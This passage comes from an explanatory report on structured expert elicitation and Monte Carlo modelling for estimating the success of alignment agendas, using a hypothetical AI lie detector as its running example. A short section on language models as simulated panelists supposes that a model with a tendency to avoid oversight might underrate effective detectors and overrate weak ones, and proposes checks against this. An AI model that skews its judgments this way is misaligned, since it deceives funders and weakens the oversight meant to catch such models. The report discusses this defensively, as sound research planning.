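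The combined distribution for Gate 3 has a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.089, and about four fifths of that variance comes from disagreement between the experts. The formula the funder used to mix drug trials with laboratory findings turns this into a beta distribution with a + b of about 1.6. Together, the five panelists had claimed knowledge equivalent to 136 imagined agendas, but they disagree so much that their combined opinion is equivalent to fewer than two. A single real detector that passed Gate 3 would raise the estimate from 35% to 60%.

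The funder will also want the chance of passing several gates, and disagreement between experts affects that figure in the same way as uncertainty between easy and hard worlds. Suppose one expert gives 0.8 for both Gate 3 and Gate 4, and another gives 0.2 for both. Averaging at each gate and then multiplying gives 0.25. Multiplying each expert's answers before averaging gives 0.34, which is the right figure if the funder can't tell which expert understands the agenda. She should therefore multiply each expert's answers across all the gates before averaging between experts.

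### Four ways to treat disagreement

IDEA is one of several established methods, which differ mainly in what happens when the experts don't agree.

| Method | How experts learn each other's views | What happens to remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries over two or more rounds | Many versions keep going until the group converges |
| SHELF | A discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on what an impartial observer would believe |
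| IDEA | One discussion of anonymous estimates | The analyst averages the final private answers, usually with equal weights |
| Cooke's classical model | They need not learn them at all | The analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions |

Delphi is a loose family of procedures, so it's hard to say how well it works. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for childbirth injuries, criticises both Delphi and committees for removing uncertainty by forcing agreement. If A and E moved to 30% because they were tired of the process, the funder would have a precise number but wouldn't know any more than before.

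The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims at a different kind of agreement. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson et al., 2021) explains that the experts don't have to change their own minds. They first privately estimate a plausible range, then a median, and then the values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. Once they have discussed their differences, they decide together what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This lets them use information that a formula would ignore, such as A's failure to answer an obvious objection. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, because a forceful panelist can influence what the group thinks is impartial.

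Holzhauer and colleagues used SHELF at Novartis to estimate an asthma drug's chance of success while its Phase 3 trials were still running, and the panel's judgements agreed well with the results. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

Their version of SHELF also includes a technique that suits a series of gates. When one quantity affects another, the experts estimate the second for several possible values of the first. The lie-detector panel could estimate the chance that a detector would survive attacks if it barely reached 95% at Gate 2, and then if it caught 99%. The funder would then already have a matching estimate when the Gate 2 result arrived.

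IDEA's equal weighting is useful for alignment agendas because it doesn't require agreement among people who have disagreed for years. Its weakness is that A and E count equally even if one is a much better judge. Roger Cooke's classical model is an attempt to correct that.

### How Cooke's scores work

In the classical model, experts answer test questions as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pₖ, and the shares that actually occur over N questions sₖ. The gap between them is

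I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, the true answers fall in the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a score of 0.83. For the second, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so only four of the ten true answers fall within the expert's 90% ranges, and the score is 0.002. The average expert in the Australian defence study was about as overconfident as the second expert.

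An expert could do quite well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' answers with a little to spare. If rₖ is the share of that range in each bin, the information is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over the questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 40 and 60 have an information score of 0.56, while 35, 40 and 45 have a score of 1.76.

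An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If those answers are typical of the two experts, the first scores 0.83 × 0.56 = 0.46 and the second scores 0.002 × 1.76 = 0.003. The first expert therefore gets more than 99% of the weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges. Analysts often also drop every expert below a cut-off, which they choose to maximise the combined distribution's score on the test questions.

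Weights can be very uneven in practice. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the risk of death within 30 days for a series of patients, and two surgical residents together received 93% of the weight. The combined estimates ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with the uneven ones.

### Whether performance weights improve the estimates

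In the first large comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and to score the results. They also scored the results with Cooke's own formula, and a method will usually look good when it is tested under these conditions.

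A fairer test is to set the weights on some questions and score them on others. Robert Clemen tried this on 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily have been luck. For 33 newer studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

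The gain came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

These comparisons still used Cooke's score, but Colson and Cooke cite a test by another team with a simpler measure. In 74% of 75 million predictions, the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one. (The enormous number comes from splitting the same questions in a great many ways.)

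Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences in experts' scores were lasting or due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each simulated expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences were due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. They estimated that perhaps a fifth of panels have no meaningful differences between members. Unequal weights would only add noise in those panels.

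Critics have objected that ten test questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that their evaluation had ignored the public data on how experts had performed. Both sides may be right, because ten questions are too few to rank two reasonably calibrated experts but enough to identify extreme overconfidence. Real experts differ by much more than 0.1. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically almost a million times the worst expert's.

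The weights can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the split.

A newer objection is that the chi-squared calculation treats each test question as a separate trial, even when the questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated cases where one surprise affects many answers at once. The usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

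### Research results as test questions

Hardly any alignment agendas have been completed, so a panel can't use them as test questions. But *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that researchers may learn the answers to test questions later in a study, after the experts have given their estimates. The funder could therefore ask about experimental results due in the next few months.

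The analyst might ask what percentage of planted lies the detector will catch when the second laboratory reruns the code, or how many of 20 planned attacks another team's monitor will stop. Each panelist gives three percentiles, and she calculates the weights when the results arrive. Forecasting new results also means that nobody can look up the answers. The Australian researchers lost more than half of their panel from the scoring, partly because their questions had published answers and some experts misread the instructions and opened the links.

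Hemming and colleagues summarise Cooke's advice as using at least ten test questions that involve real uncertainty and resemble the questions of interest. They also suggest using the same format for both kinds of question, because asking for ratios in some questions and counts in others confused their experts. A question about Gate 3 in the form "how many of 100" should therefore go with test questions about counts or percentages.

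Calleo's objection is particularly serious here. Suppose all ten questions concern detectors on the same new model, and the model turns out to be much harder to read than anyone expected. Every result will be low, and a careful expert will appear badly miscalibrated because of a single surprise. Adding more questions about that model would help little. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions. The funder should spread her questions over different laboratories, models and methods.

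A larger concern is that skill at predicting next month's experiment may not carry over to predicting which methods will survive a determined attack in three years. Cooke's cross-validation can't settle this, because it only uses experts' performance on some test questions to predict their performance on others.

For the lie detector, it would be sensible for the funder to start with equal weights and use the first ten results to check whether the panel's combined ranges are too narrow. If those results show that one panelist is wildly overconfident, the funder has good reason to reduce that person's weight. The funder would need many more results, from unrelated experiments, to give one person nearly all the weight.

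### Who should judge

Expert E, who is on the detector's team, knows more about its weaknesses than anyone else on the panel, but E's job depends on its success. Brown calls the resulting distortion motivational bias, and notes that it can raise or lower an estimate. A manager may understate a project's cost to win approval, while an engineer may overstate the cost of a design he opposes. Expert B, whose rival agenda competes for the same money, may have as much reason to give a low estimate as E has to give a high one.

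Some evidence suggests that such ties affect stated probabilities. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* found that people's relation to a project and their rank in the organisation both helped explain why their estimates of its technical success differed. This doesn't prove that insiders are biased, because people close to a project also know different things about it.

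*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes two rounds of expert elicitation in a large US study of nuclear safety. The first relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised it. For the second, the organisers used about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. They trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them break difficult questions into parts, interviewed them individually and documented the resulting 1,000 or so probability distributions. Reviewers received the second round much better, which shows that it was more credible, though not necessarily more accurate. Because the organisers changed so much at once, nobody can say how much the outside experts contributed to the improvement.

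Anyone who excludes experts with a stake in a high answer should also exclude those with a stake in a low one, because removing only the obvious advocate can introduce a new bias. The lie-detector panel's average is 35% with everyone included, 26% without E, and 31% without both E and B.

Alignment is a small field, and excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody who understands the method. A workable compromise lets E and B write the strongest cases for and against the detector in the evidence file and answer questions during the discussion. Their estimates go on the record, but the average includes only the other three panelists' estimates. Each panelist should also declare their employer, funding and any competing work, so that readers can recalculate the average under a different rule.

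Three people is a very small panel, so the funder should look for more in neighbouring fields. Computer security researchers know how systems fail under attack and rarely depend on alignment funding. If there are enough qualified people, she can choose among them at random, as one team did for a trial in a rare bone disease. Random selection guards against a panel of only those keenest to take part.

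### The 2025 survey of alignment experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to such a panel for the whole field, *Expert Survey*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings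 to get a "promise" score.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
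| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |

Respondents generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The last two rows, whose promise scores were calculated from the published averages, are closer to agendas in the usual sense. Respondents considered both important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. (Iterated distillation and amplification uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, by breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check.)

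The ranking rests on very few answers. Only three people rated the top area's importance and only four rated its tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings. They presented the top 15 as areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of those have tractability ratings of 3.86 and 3.5. They had asked people to rate areas in which they had expertise, so respondents may have favoured their own work, and they couldn't check this because the answers were anonymous. They recommended treating the results as directional.

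These ratings would not supply the transition probabilities that a pipeline model needs, even with thousands of respondents. The importance statement assumes that the research has succeeded, so it measures how valuable success would be, not how likely it is. Tractability is closer, but it measures the effect of extra money. A well-funded agenda that will almost certainly succeed could get a low rating because another $10 million would change nothing, while an agenda that will probably fail could get a high one because the money would fund a useful first experiment. "Significant, measurable" progress is also too vague to serve as a gate between stages, since two respondents could agree with the statement while imagining quite different results.

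A further problem is that nothing in the survey justifies treating a 4, which means "agree", as twice as much as a 2 or as an 80% chance. Multiplying such ratings can even make the order depend on how the scale is numbered. Research on how language models reason has a promise score of 17.5, just ahead of evaluation methods at 17.4. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the scores would have been 10.0 and 10.1, reversing the order.

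A funder could still use the survey to decide which agendas deserve a proper panel, and to find areas where people who know the work disagree. To get a transition probability for eliciting latent knowledge, she would have to name a gate, a budget and a deadline, then ask experts how many of 100 such attempts would pass.

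## Using language models as panel members

The lie detector's funder found only five people who could judge Gate 3, and two of them had a stake in the answer. Human panels are also slow. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, long enough for a new model or kind of attack to make the evidence file outdated. A language model can read the same file and answer within minutes, and the funder can rerun the panel whenever the evidence changes. Each run can also start without the earlier estimates, so they don't anchor the new one.

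### How Scalable Delphi works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model, including the facilitator's. They instructed one model to answer as five experts. For questions about cyberattacks, these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

Each simulated expert gets a description of its background and way of reasoning, the exact quantity to estimate, and the evidence. It gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing the other four experts' answers. The model then acts as mediator and summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments, without attributing them to anyone or recommending a number. The simulated experts read this summary and revise or confirm their estimates. The panel's estimate is the average of these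 final answers.

Lorenz and Fritz ran such panels on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which are now well behind the best models. They first had the panels estimate the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, where they could check the answers. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. The correlation between estimates and true values ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, the average error was under five percentage points.

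They then removed evidence to see what the estimates depended on. Without the names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to around zero. On BountyBench it stayed at about 0.82, because the table of ten agents and three kinds of task had enough of a pattern that a missing value could be estimated from the other numbers alone.

This is encouraging for quantities that closely resemble others with known values, but an alignment gate has hardly any such comparisons. For example, there is no table of pass rates for lie detectors from which to estimate a missing one.

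### Agreement with human panels

The other tests compared the simulated panels with real ones. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two human panels how likely an attacker would be to succeed at developing malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

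A panel within 5.0 points of one group must be at least 11.6 points from the other, and at most one group can be right, so closeness to either group doesn't show that the panel is accurate. A model that has learned from what specialists write may also repeat a mistake that most of them share, and its agreement with them would then make the mistake look better supported.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of cyberattacks and asked experts how much AI would help the attackers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated ten of the estimates for ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. For example, given a baseline of ten groups of attackers, the human experts gave a median of 30 groups for the most capable AI, compared with 27 from GPT-5.1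 and 175 from Opus 4.1.

Most of the simulated experts misread one question. The evidence sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts estimated the payment by victims who do pay, as intended. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The only Opus expert who read the question as intended first answered $575,000, but the discussion made this answer worse, because the expert lowered it to $275,000 after learning from the mediator's summary that it was an outlier.

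When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The multiplication had not appeared in the Opus experts' written reasons, only in the longer record of the model's reasoning. A funder who reads only the written reasons could therefore miss such an error.

The ice-sheet test went much further into the future. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates by 22 specialists of how much melting in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz created simulated glacier and climate specialists and compared their estimates with those of the 14 human experts with usable answers. For 2050 with high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus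 4.1's was close to it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The published answers may have been in both models' training data, but neither model reproduced them.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran GPT-5.1's panel with ice measurements made after 2018. Its medians fell by 11–28%, including a drop from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for 2300 with high warming. A human panel would have had to reconvene to make this update. It's unclear whether the update was the right size, because the new data covered six years at most and differed from the earlier trend by no more than 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet, within the measurement error.

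Across all these studies, the simulated panels agreed with people most on estimates near a known starting point and least on distant extrapolations. Gate 3 is closer to a distant extrapolation, because the record contains few detectors that anyone has seriously attacked.

### AutoElicit

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used language models to produce prior distributions instead of single estimates. The priors were for the weights in linear models, which multiply each known feature of a case by a weight and add the results. For each weight, they asked a language model for a mean and a standard deviation in 100 wordings, made by combining ten versions of the instructions with ten of the question. Each answer defined a normal distribution, and the prior was a weighted mixture of all 100. They then used Bayes' rule to update the prior on real data.

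They tested this on an artificial equation and five medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, hypothyroidism and breast cancer, predicting the progression of diabetes, and detecting urinary infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. The last test is the most convincing because its data, from 78 people, were private, so they could not have been in the models' training data. With the elicited priors, about 15 labelled examples were enough to match the best accuracy reached with an uninformative prior, which saved 220 days of collecting labels.

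For heart disease, GPT-3.5's prior was no better than an uninformative one, although two other models did considerably better. GPT-3.5 also seemed to use different weights when it predicted cases directly than when it stated a prior. The lie detector's funder could check for this mismatch by asking a model for the pass rate at Gate 3 and, separately, whether each of many imaginary detectors would pass.

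She could also ask the model for a beta distribution 100 times, wording the question differently each time. The variation between the answers would show how sensitive the model is to phrasing, but the answers would not be equivalent to the judgments of 100 independent experts.

To decide whether an elicited prior is worth using, Capstick and colleagues suggest the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one prior than under another. Suppose the model's answers amount to Beta(2, 8), a mean of 20%, and four detectors then fail. The probability of four failures is

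8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 × 11/13 ≈ 0.46

under the model's prior and 0.20 under the uniform prior, a Bayes factor of only 2.3. The medical tasks supplied dozens of outcomes for such a comparison, while an alignment gate may supply one or two a year.

### What the risk modellers wanted

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants regarded human specialists as the most valid source of estimates. But few specialists also understand how AI is developing, and asking them is expensive, so the participants strongly wanted to find out whether simulated experts could replace or supplement them. Some worried that the method was new and had little evidence behind it.

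Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates reflect whatever was in the training data, and that policymakers may distrust them even if they are accurate. They see a circularity too, because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. As models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their answers might become biased in ways that serve some other aim. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend a structured process with human oversight. They also caution that AutoElicit's medical tasks were much better defined than most questions about AI risk.

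They rank comparing different models above comparing prompts in their research priorities, and Lorenz and Fritz's results support that order. In the first round on the ransomware questions, two simulated experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between experts shrank to 0.5, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Most of the variety in a panel thus came from the choice of model rather than the experts' invented backgrounds.

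### How many experts a simulated panel is worth

If every panelist's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of N answers has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

Independent panelists would give σ²/N. The panel is therefore worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent members. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured ρ using 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Each model's answers to a question scattered around a typical answer, which was often wrong. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the typical error, which accounted for about 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model were worth 1.1 independent ones.

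Three rounds of debate among the models reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. A simulated panel that converges may therefore look much more certain without being any more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz suggest treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty.

A panel that uses several base models can still make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

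| Panel | Correlation of errors | Five members are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Models from three leading developers | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 2.3–3.6 | 3.3–10 |

The figures come from different kinds of questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were small and answered without extended reasoning, and Spiro's are now old. Part of the correlation Spiro found would arise even without shared thinking, just as two people who independently say 50% for every coin toss make identical errors.

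Newer models won't necessarily be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 91% for the best single model.

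Using several base models still helps a little. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, a team that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, although it did not beat the best single-model team. Disagreement between models is also a useful warning, as when one of two models expected 27 groups of attackers and the other expected 175.

The number of simulated members matters when the funder combines their estimates with those of people. Her five human panelists average 35% for Gate 3. If five experts simulated on one model all say 20%, counting each as a full member lowers the average to 27%. Counting all five as one member, which is closer to the weight they deserve, lowers it only to 32%.

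### Testing a simulated panel on alignment gates

Since a rerun is so cheap (Lorenz and Fritz's replication of Murray's study cost $1.69), the funder can remove one item from the evidence file at a time. Suppose the panel gives these answers for Gate 3, all of them invented:

| Evidence file | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 28% |
| Without the attacks on earlier detectors | 51% |
| Without the Gate 2 results | 27% |
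| Without the laboratory's name | 19% |

The attacks on earlier detectors lower the estimate a great deal, which seems reasonable. But the Gate 2 results barely change it, although they are the best evidence about this detector, and the laboratory's name adds nine points. The funder could leave out the name and find out why the panel made so little use of the results. The exercise can expose a bad reason for an estimate, but it can't show that 28% is right.

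Checking the panel against past agendas is harder because the models' training data may include the outcomes. Any current model's training data shows that RLHF became standard, and removing the name wouldn't help because the model can identify RLHF from a description of the method. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probable leaks because all three models had answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence. Lorenz and Fritz checked for leaks by having models estimate the Cybench scores without any evidence. The errors in these estimates were about three to four times as large as the panels', so memorization alone could not explain the panels' accuracy.

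A model trained before the outcome would give a cleaner test, but it would be weaker than the one the funder plans to use. She would do better to give the simulated panel the same questions about forthcoming experiments that she gives her human panelists. Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so she should word about half of those questions to make "yes" mean failure.

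The circularity that worried Jackson and colleagues is more serious for a lie detector than for most risk estimates, because the detector is meant to catch models like the ones on the panel. If training had given a model a tendency to avoid oversight, it might underrate effective detectors and overrate weak ones. These studies did not find such a bias, but they were not designed to look for it. Good scores on neutral test questions would not rule it out, because the bias might appear only on questions about oversight.

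Using several base models offers some protection, unless they all share the same tendency. The funder can also describe the detector as a tool for another purpose, such as finding faults in medical software, and see whether the estimate changes. For gates where the conflict is this direct, she could treat the model as she treated the member of the detector's own team, and put its arguments in the evidence file but leave its estimate out of the average.

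## Carrying uncertainty through the model by Monte Carlo

The lie detector's funder now has a distribution for each gate instead of a single number. For Gate 2, she has the Beta(2, 3) she built from drug trials, laboratory findings and two real cases. Suppose she chooses Beta(3, 2) for Gate 1, Beta(1.5, 3.5) for Gate 3 and Beta(2.5, 2.5) for Gate 4, all three invented for this example. Each distribution has the weight of five imagined agendas. The means, in gate order, are still 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so their product is still 3.6%, but she doesn't yet know how far the true chance could be from 3.6%, or which of her decisions that would affect.

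The usual way to carry uncertainty through the model is Monte Carlo propagation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and computes the model's output for each set of values.

### The algorithm

1. Draw one value for each transition probability from its distribution, and one duration for each stage.
2. Multiply the probabilities to get the agenda's chance of success in this draw, and add up the durations.
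3. Record both results.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 at least 10,000 times.
5. Summarise the recorded results by their mean and percentiles, or by the share of draws above some threshold.

One draw might give probabilities of 0.71, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.58 for the four gates, which multiply to 3.2%. The same draw might give durations of 14, 19, 9 and 17 months for the stages, which add up to 59 months.

Durations aren't confined to values between 0 and 1, so an ordinary beta distribution doesn't fit them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a PERT distribution for such quantities. This is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b, with its peak at m and its mean at (a + 4m + b)/6. If each stage of the lie-detector agenda takes at least half of its allotted time, most probably three quarters, and at most all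 of it, the mean total is three quarters of 78 months, or 4.9 years, and about nine draws in ten lie between 4.4 and 5.4 years. The range is narrow because a stage that overruns has failed its gate by definition, so the transition probabilities already include the risk of long delays.

The same loop can include a deadline if each draw also picks an arrival date for the systems the detector is meant for. If those systems have a 50% chance of arriving within five years, with the same chance of arrival in each year, the detector passes all its gates before the systems arrive in about 1.8% of draws.

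In step 2, the funder could instead simulate each gate as a pass or a fail by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a pass if it is below the transition probability. This gives the same average but needs about 21 times as many draws for the same precision. After 10,000 draws, the standard error of the average is about 0.19 percentage points if she simulates passes and failures, compared with 0.04 if she multiplies the probabilities. Simulating passes and failures becomes useful when later spending depends on earlier results, as in a fund with a fixed budget.

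More draws make the calculation more precise but add no evidence about the gates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) separates expert judgment, which estimates probabilities where data are missing, from Monte Carlo, which shows the range of outcomes those estimates imply.

### The mean and spread of the product

The funder can check the simulated mean by hand if the draws are independent. The mean of the product is then the product of the means, which is still 0.036.

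For the standard deviation she also needs the mean of p² at each gate. This is the chance of two passes in a row. The first pass has a probability of a/(a + b), and it turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b), so

mean of p² = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

With a + b = 5, this is a(a + 1)/30, which gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.125 and 0.292 for the four gates. Their product is 0.002917. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance:

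0.002917 − 0.036² = 0.001621

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.040, which is larger than the mean. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the distribution must be lopsided. About two thirds of the draws are below 3.6%, and the median is a little over 2%. The 90% range runs from about 0.2% to 12%.

If the funder is only deciding whether to back this one agenda, and can't learn more first, she can ignore the spread. Her chance of success is 3.6%, the same as if she knew every transition probability exactly. The spread matters when she expects to try repeatedly, funds several agendas that have something in common, or can pay to learn more before she decides.

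### How many attempts to expect

If an attempt succeeds with a known probability p, the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p. When p is uncertain, the funder has to average 1/p over its distribution, and small values of p then count heavily. For Beta(a, b), dividing the density by p lowers the exponent of p by one, and the average is

(a + b − 1)/(a − 1)

if a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

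Suppose one detector in four has passed a gate. The priors introduced earlier give similar estimates of the pass rate but very different numbers of attempts.

| Prior | After one pass in four | Mean pass rate | Expected attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance of a pass | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Jeffreys | Beta(1.5, 3.5) | 0.30 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
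| Haldane | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | infinite | 3 | 27 |

The infinite value comes entirely from pass rates close to zero. Under Beta(1, 3), a pass rate between 0.5% and 1% is unlikely, but it would require so many attempts that it adds about two to the average. Rates between 0.25% and 0.5% are half as likely and require twice as many attempts, so they add another two, and each further halving adds two more, without end. No funder would keep trying that long. A funder would do better to ask how likely she is to succeed within the number of attempts she can afford, which has a sensible answer under all three priors.

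The whole agenda has the same problem. Imagine a series of detectors that share the four unknown pass rates. Dividing 1 by 3.6% suggests 28 attempts, but averaging 1/p at each gate and multiplying gives

2 × 4 × 8 × 2.67 ≈ 171

A simulation would also estimate this figure badly. The number of attempts has infinite variance because a is at most 2 at Gates 2 and 3, so one draw with a tiny pass rate can noticeably shift the average of thousands of draws.

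### Agendas that fail together

If a funder backs n agendas, each with a known 3.6% chance of success and independent outcomes, the probability that all of them fail is 0.964ⁿ. This first falls below 10% at n = 63, so the funder needs 63 agendas for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose the agendas share an unknown success rate, which is equally likely to be 7% or 0.2%. The average is still 3.6%, and 63 agendas still produce 2.3 successes on average. But the chance of at least one success is only 55%, because at the lower rate 63 agendas will probably all fail. For a 90% chance, the funder needs n to satisfy

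½ × 0.93ⁿ + ½ × 0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.1

which takes about 804 agendas, far more than the whole field contains.

She can avoid much of that expense by not starting them all at once. If the first 30 fail, the probability that the true rate is 0.2% rises from 50% to 89%, and the next agenda's chance of success falls to 0.9%. She could then stop or look for a different kind of agenda.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how extreme this effect can be. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between estimates that imply many alien civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. In their toy example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations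 on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random and applied the same draw to every star, the galaxy had no civilisations 21% of the time.

### Why alignment agendas might share their fate

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines why several alignment techniques, used together as layers of protection, might fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly, which is no safer than using one technique.

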